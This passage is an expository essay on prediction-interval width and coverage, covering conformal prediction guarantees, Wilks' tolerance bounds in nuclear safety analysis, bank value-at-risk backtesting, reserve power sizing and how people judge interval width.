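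A fixed penalty per unit of width can also reward forecasters for issuing zero-width intervals when outcomes are hardest to forecast, a problem known as Casella's paradox. Suppose a forecaster loses 0.2 points for each unit of width and gains 1 point for each outcome covered. With a standard deviation of 1, an accurate 90% interval loses 0.66 points and gains 0.9 on average, a net gain. With a standard deviation of 2, it loses 1.32 points and still gains 0.9, so the forecaster would do better to issue a zero-width interval, which scores 0.

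Askanazi and colleagues also criticize the interval score. It favors intervals that miss equally often on each side, but a forecaster who is asked only for a 75% interval might aim for the shortest one. In their example with a skewed distribution, the shortest 75% interval is 0.13 wide and scores 0.29. An interval that is 0.19 wide and covers only 70% gets a better score, 0.26, because its ends are closer to the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles. They suggest that forecasters issue complete probability distributions instead of intervals, since distributions are easier to compare.

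This objection is weak for intervals fitted with quantile loss, because the two quantile levels are known from the start. A researcher can avoid the problem when using the interval score by telling all the forecasters which levels to use. The objection to treating coverage as a minimum still stands, and it conflicts with the view of Bai and colleagues that over-coverage is usually tolerable while under-coverage is a failure.

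Which view is right depends on the user. Bai and colleagues have the right priorities for someone who has promised a minimum level or faces costs like the linex function, but not for someone with proportional costs. In the grid operator's case, where a shortfall costs nine times as much as an excess, a bound with 95% coverage is slightly more expensive than one with 85%. An operator choosing by coverage alone would reject the cheaper bound, whereas one using the quantile loss at the critical ratio would choose it.

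## Guarantees, penalties and the price of extra width

Some users have obligations that the critical ratio doesn't account for. A nuclear engineer may have to guarantee the coverage of the single bound in a safety report, and a bank pays a penalty if its losses exceed its stated limits too often. Wider intervals can then be worthwhile, provided the extra width goes to the cases that need it.

### One bound from one calibration sample

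The conformal guarantee holds on average over the held-out samples a forecaster might have drawn. The forecaster draws only one, and the intervals corrected with it have a fixed true coverage that may be above or below the stated level. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns doctors that an unlucky sample can leave a model with poor coverage even though the theorem holds.

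A correction that uses the k-th smallest of the m held-out scores covers the share of all possible scores at or below that score. If the scores are independent and continuous, the shares for the m scores behave like m random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Coverage therefore varies like the k-th smallest of these numbers, which follows a beta distribution with mean k/(m + 1) and a standard deviation of about √(c(1 − c)/m). Angelopoulos and Bates credit the result to Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), which also explains how such guarantees follow from classical work on tolerance intervals.

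The table applies this to a 90% stated level.

| Held-out points | Average coverage (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Samples that give less than 90% (%) | Coverage that 95% of samples exceed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.2 | 4.1 | 43 | 82.6 |
| 100 | 90.1 | 3.0 | 45 | 84.8 |
| 1,000 | 90.0 | 0.9 | 48 | 88.4 |

Coverage centred on 90% falls below 90% about half the time. More data makes these shortfalls smaller but not less frequent. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 data points enough for most purposes.

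Many applications have far fewer data points. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) discusses aircraft design, where engineers replace slow simulations with fast approximate models. The models' errors differ between parts of the aircraft, so each region needs its own correction, and even a large dataset may contain few points from a given region. If an engineer corrects 20 regions separately with 50 points each, the intervals for about nine of the regions will probably cover less than 90% of outcomes.

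One remedy is to guarantee a minimum coverage instead of an average, for example at least 90% with 95% confidence. The forecaster corrects the interval using the r-th smallest of m held-out scores. Coverage falls below 90% if that score is among the lowest 90% of all possible scores, which happens when at least r of the m scores are in that range. The forecaster calculates the probability of this from the binomial distribution and raises r until it is 5% or less.

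| Held-out points | Rank for 90% on average | Rank for at least 90% with 95% confidence | Average coverage at the higher rank (%) | Extra width for normal errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 49 | 96.1 | 27 |
| 100 | 91 | 96 | 95.0 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 916 | 91.5 | 5 |

With 100 points, using the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st reduces the chance of covering less than 90% from 45% to about 2%, but makes the intervals a fifth wider. With fewer than 29 points, even using the largest score can't bring that chance below 5%, because 28 scores all fall in the lowest 90% with a probability of 0.9^28, or 5.2%.

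Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest accepting a lower minimum coverage or less confidence if the intervals become too wide to be useful. A forecaster can also keep the standard 90% correction and state a lower guarantee. With 100 calibration points, the corrected intervals already cover at least 84% of outcomes with 95% confidence.

Vovk's simpler rule is to raise the stated level by √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), where δ is the acceptable chance of falling short and m is the number of calibration points. With δ = 5% and 1,000 points, this raises a 90% target to 93.9% and makes the intervals 14% wider, compared with 5% for the binomial calculation. With 100 points, the target exceeds 100%. The binomial calculation uses the same data and gives narrower intervals, so there is little reason to use the simpler rule now that software can do the binomial calculation.

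Either guarantee can fail when the data are dependent or conditions change. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that coverage then need not follow the beta distribution. With dependent errors, coverage would usually vary more than the table shows.

### The largest of 59 runs

A tolerance interval contains at least a given share of outcomes with a given confidence. The idea is much older than conformal prediction. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, traces it to Walter Shewhart, who wanted such limits for manufactured items. In 1941 Samuel Wilks showed that ranked observations could serve as the limits, whatever the distribution of the outcomes. Proschan later compared intervals that contain a given share on average with those that contain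 at least that share with a stated confidence.

The best-known application takes the largest of 59 independent results as an upper bound. The bound covers less than 95% of outcomes only if all 59 results fall in the lowest 95%, which has probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. So the largest of 59 covers at least 95% of outcomes with 95.2% confidence. With 58 results, the confidence would be just under 95%.

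Nuclear engineers use the rule to check what would happen if a reactor lost its coolant. According to Mendizábal Sanz, US regulations from 1974 required very pessimistic assumptions at each step of this calculation. In 1989 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, revised the regulations to accept a best estimate combined with a statistical allowance for uncertainty, provided the results met the safety limits with a high probability. Official guidance set that probability at 95%.

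The guidance included little about the uncertainty from running only a limited number of simulations. GRS, a German company, addressed this with Wilks's method at 95% confidence. An engineer runs the simulation 59 times with randomly chosen values for the uncertain inputs, and the highest fuel cladding temperature has to stay below the legal limit. According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, the method became popular because it is simple and fits existing regulations.

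The 59-run bound adds a lot of width. On average it covers 59/60 of outcomes, or 98.3%. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on normally distributed outcomes whose true 95% quantile is 1.645. The average bound was 2.313, which is 41% too high. They also tested versions that use more runs and take the second-largest result, the third-largest, and so on. All the versions in the table guarantee at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence. The last column shows how often each version would reject a design that has only a 1% chance of exceeding the legal limit, well within the permitted 5%.

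| Runs | Result used as the bound | Average coverage (%) | Average excess over the true quantile (%) | Chance of rejecting the design (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Largest | 98.3 | 41 | 45 |
| 93 | Second largest | 97.9 | 29 | 24 |
| 124 | Third largest | 97.6 | 24 | 13 |
| 153 | Fourth largest | 97.4 | 21 | 7 |
| 181 | Fifth largest | 97.3 | 19 | 4 |

With 59 runs, an engineer would reject this safe design nearly half the time because at least one result would exceed the limit. With 153 runs, the chance of rejecting it is 7%, and the guarantee is just as strong. Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for one of Idaho National Laboratory's reactor codes. If a run takes minutes, the extra runs cost much less than redesigning a reactor to satisfy an unnecessarily high bound.

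Assuming a distribution can also reduce the excess. If outcomes are normal, the average of 59 results plus about 2.0 standard deviations gives the same guarantee, and the bound is only about 23% too high. But the guarantee fails if the upper tail is heavier than a normal one, and 59 results are too few to check the tail reliably.

The rule also depends on the engineer drawing only one sample. Suppose the chance of exceeding the legal limit is just over the permitted 5%. A single set of 59 runs passes about 5% of the time, but an engineer who tries five sets and reports the best has a 22% chance of passing. Mendizábal Sanz says trying another sample after a failure invalidates the analysis. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the seed, the number that determines which random inputs the computer generates, or by checking that an automatic process chose it.

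Results in a safety report often have to meet several limits at once. A loss-of-coolant analysis, for example, has limits on cladding temperature, local cladding oxidation and oxidation across the core. Separate 95% bounds on the three quantities don't ensure that all three will stay within bounds 95% of the time. An engineer who uses the largest result for each quantity as its bound needs 124 runs to guarantee that joint coverage with 95% confidence.

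Whether 95% is high enough depends on the other safety margins. Mendizábal Sanz notes that the accident scenarios are deliberately severe and that the legal limits are well below the point where damage begins. The regulator can therefore accept a moderate statistical level. This is sensible if someone tracks all the margins together, but it means the remaining 5% is not the chance of an accident damaging the reactor.

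### Loss limits at banks

Banks have a different reason to widen their bounds, because regulators count their misses. Each day, a large bank estimates its value at risk, the loss that its trading should exceed on only 1% of days. This estimate is a one-sided 99% bound. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, adopted rules that set a bank's required capital against trading losses at three or more times this estimate.

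The supervisor checked the limit against the previous year of results. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate 99% limit 2.5 times on average. The multiplier stayed at 3 for up to four exceedances, rose to 3.4 for five, and reached 4 for ten or more. The current Basel framework calculates capital from the average loss beyond a 97.5% limit, with a multiplier that ranges from 1.5 to 2. It still counts exceedances of a 99% limit, and the multiplier still starts to rise at the fifth.

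The next table shows whether a bank should widen its limit to avoid the penalty under the 1996 schedule, assuming normally distributed losses and independent days.

| Actual coverage of the limit (%) | Size of the limit (standard deviations) | Chance of five or more exceedances (%) | Average multiplier | Expected capital, accurate limit = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.0 | 2.05 | 56 | 3.32 | 96 |
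| 99.0 | 2.33 | 11 | 3.05 | 100 |
| 99.5 | 2.58 | 1 | 3.00 | 109 |

Raising coverage to 99.5% almost eliminates the penalty, but the higher limit adds more to the capital requirement than the bank saves. Lowering coverage to 98% more than doubles the expected number of penalties but still reduces the capital requirement by 4%. The schedule alone therefore gives banks a small reason to understate their risk. Too many exceedances also bring closer supervision and damage a bank's reputation, which may encourage banks to choose higher coverage.

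Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* that Canada's six largest banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%. The banks' daily losses exceeded the 99% limit on only 2 of 7,354 trading days, although an accurate limit would have been exceeded on about 74. Perignon and colleagues attribute this partly to extreme caution and partly to the banks underestimating, when they added up the risks of different businesses, how often gains in one would offset losses in another.

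Such wide limits may not remain wide enough when markets change. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large US banks before and during the financial crisis, which they date from June 2007. Before the crisis, the limits were on average about twice as large as necessary, and losses at most banks almost never exceeded them. During the crisis, losses exceeded the limits on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two.

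Over the whole period, the exceedance rates of four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%. Their average coverage was therefore acceptable, but almost all of their misses came during the crisis, when a bank was least able to absorb losses.

The main problem was that the limits adjusted too slowly. Most of the banks calculated them from one to five years of past market movements, so calm years still influenced the limits after markets had become volatile. O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' limits with limits from GARCH, the volatility model mentioned earlier, which reacts quickly to recent changes. Before the crisis, a GARCH limit with normal errors was exceeded on 0.9% of days on average, although it was much lower than the banks' limits. During the crisis it was exceeded too often, but less often than the banks' limits, and the exceedances didn't cluster.

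The GARCH limits had their own weakness, as they rose too far after a single very large loss. The banks' limits also measured only losses on trading positions, while the reported results included fees and interest, which usually made them look better. This explains some of the apparent caution before the crisis. (Banks have had to exclude this income from the comparison under Basel rules that took effect in 2013.)

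Fixing this by raising every limit by the same factor would have been expensive. At the three better-performing banks, the average limit during the crisis was only 40% to 70% of the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days. Closing that gap would have meant multiplying the limits by between 1.4 and 2.5. But the limits had already been about twice as large as necessary before the crisis, so the same factors would have made them roughly three to five times as large as necessary in those years. The other two banks would have needed a factor of more than three. A bank that raised its limits only when volatility increased would have needed much less capital in calm years.

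Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found a similar pattern in 497 quarterly reports from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. An accurate limit should be exceeded 0.63 times per quarter on average.

| Period | Average exceedances per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
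| Whole period | 0.54 |

Begley and colleagues argue that banks understate their risk when capital is scarce, so models that react slowly are only part of the explanation. A bank with little capital benefits immediately from reporting a low limit, while any penalty comes later, if at all. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, its exceedances in the following quarter rose by 1.17, more than twice the average. The comparison controlled for permanent differences between banks and for market-wide changes in each quarter.

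Banks with falling capital may instead have had worse models during the crisis. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the threshold at which penalties begin. Banks just above it have already incurred many of the costs of extra supervision, so they have less to lose from further exceedances. They had almost five times as many exceedances in the next quarter as banks just below it. This supports the incentive explanation, but exceedances also cluster in time, so a bank that has just had five would probably have more in the next quarter than a bank that has just had four, even if both reported honestly. The evidence on equity capital seems more convincing, especially because banks' limits also responded less to past market volatility when their capital was low.

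The Basel multiplier is itself a uniform widening. But a bank applies it after reporting the 99% limit, so a supervisor can still check whether losses exceed the limit on about 1% of days, as they should. If each bank built its own safety factor into the limit, the supervisor couldn't tell a cautious bank from one with a poor model that had been lucky so far.

### Reserve power

Wider intervals raise costs more directly for electricity operators. Operators keep spare generating capacity ready in case demand exceeds the forecast or wind and solar output falls short of it. *Large width penalization for neural network-based prediction interval estimation* (Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri, 2024) explains that they use prediction intervals to decide how much to keep, so wider intervals lead to larger reserves and higher costs.

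The right amount of reserve depends on what happens when it runs out. Suppose, for illustration, that each megawatt of reserve costs $10 an hour whether or not the operator uses it, and that forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. Suppose also that each missing megawatt-hour costs $200 if the operator can cover the shortage with emergency imports, and $2,000 if customers lose power.

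| Chance that the reserve is sufficient (%) | Reserve (MW) | Hourly cost with imports ($) | Hourly cost with power cuts ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.0 | 164 | 2,060 | 5,820 |
| 99.0 | 233 | 2,390 | 3,000 |
| 99.5 | 258 | 2,610 | 2,890 |
| 99.9 | 309 | 3,100 | 3,150 |

If imports can cover a shortfall, the cheapest coverage level is 95%, and keeping enough reserve for 99.5% raises the cost by about a quarter. If a shortfall leads to power cuts, the cheapest level is 99.5%, and keeping enough for only 95% doubles the cost. An operator unsure whether imports will be available should therefore lean towards the larger reserve.

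As with the banks, a reserve that adjusts to the uncertainty is cheaper than a fixed one. Suppose the standard deviation is 50 megawatts in the quiet half of all hours and 150 in the unsettled half. An operator who adjusts the reserve each hour needs an average of 258 megawatts for 99.5% coverage. A fixed reserve would have to be 349 megawatts, or 35% more, and would cover nearly all the quiet hours but only 99% of the unsettled ones.

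Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri are especially concerned about the widest intervals. Operators often plan for the worst case, so a few very wide intervals can lead them to keep more reserve at all times. They propose training a neural network with a loss function that penalises the widest intervals more heavily while keeping average coverage at the target. In their tests on artificial data, this made the widest intervals considerably narrower and kept the intended coverage.

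Narrowing the intervals is useful if they were wider than the uncertainty justified. If they were accurate, narrowing them would move misses into the hours that are hardest to forecast, as the coverage width-based criterion does. Letting the reserve vary from hour to hour would solve the original planning problem without making the forecasts less accurate.

### How people judge width

Forecasters may also choose a width to please their readers. In experiments published in 1995, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people to choose between estimates after telling them the correct answer. One question was how much the US federal government spent on education in 1987, and the answer was $22.5 billion. Most people preferred an estimate of $18 billion to $20 billion, which missed the answer, over one of $20 billion to $40 billion, which contained it.

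This preference is reasonable for some purposes. The narrow estimate was only $2.5 billion too low, and the wide one was not very informative. The narrow estimate would also have the better interval score if both were intervals with a stated level below about 72%. At 90%, the wide one would score much better, with 20 compared with 52 (lower is better). The people in the experiment had no stated level to go by, so their choices don't show that they would ignore one.

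Yaniv and Foster's later study, from 1997, connects this preference with the estimates people give. When they asked people for ranges that should contain the answer 95% of the time, the ranges contained it less than half the time. They explain that people try to be informative as well as accurate, as in ordinary conversation. Forecasters who widen intervals to avoid complaints about misses may therefore find that readers consider the forecasts useless, but those who narrow them to look informative will miss too often. Publishing measured coverage gives readers a better basis for judgement than either approach.

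### Labels that match coverage

An inaccurate coverage label causes problems for readers who have their own costs, even when the bound covers more than stated. Suppose a forecaster labels an upper bound as 90% when it covers 98% of outcomes. For a standard normal outcome, the bound is 2.05 instead of 1.28. A reader whose shortages cost nine times as much per unit as excesses wants a 90% bound and uses this one unadjusted. The reader's expected cost is then 21% higher than with an accurate 90% bound.

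Suppose another reader has a cost ratio of 49 to 1 and so needs 98% coverage. The published bound is exactly right for this reader, but its 90% label makes it look too low. If the reader assumes normal errors and scales the bound up from 90% to 98%, the new bound is 3.29 standard deviations, which covers 99.95% of outcomes. The reader then pays 36% more than necessary, because the forecaster had already added the same safety margin.

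The simplest remedy is to state the level the bound achieves. If 980 of 1,000 independent test outcomes fall within it, the forecaster can call it a 98% bound and add that, with 95% confidence, it covers at least 97% of outcomes from the same source. If the forecaster promised a minimum, the label should give both the minimum and the confidence level, such as "at least 90% of outcomes, with 95% confidence". This label is accurate even if average coverage is 95%, because it describes a tolerance bound. Several accurate quantiles would serve readers with different costs better, because each reader could choose the one closest to their own critical ratio.

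Forecasters should also state on the label when and under what conditions they measured coverage. The Canadian banks' losses exceeded their 99% limits on 2 of 7,354 days, which would have justified relabelling them as 99.97% limits. If the US banks had relabelled their limits based on their calm years, the labels would have been most reassuring just before the crisis, when losses exceeded the limits on as many as one day in ten.
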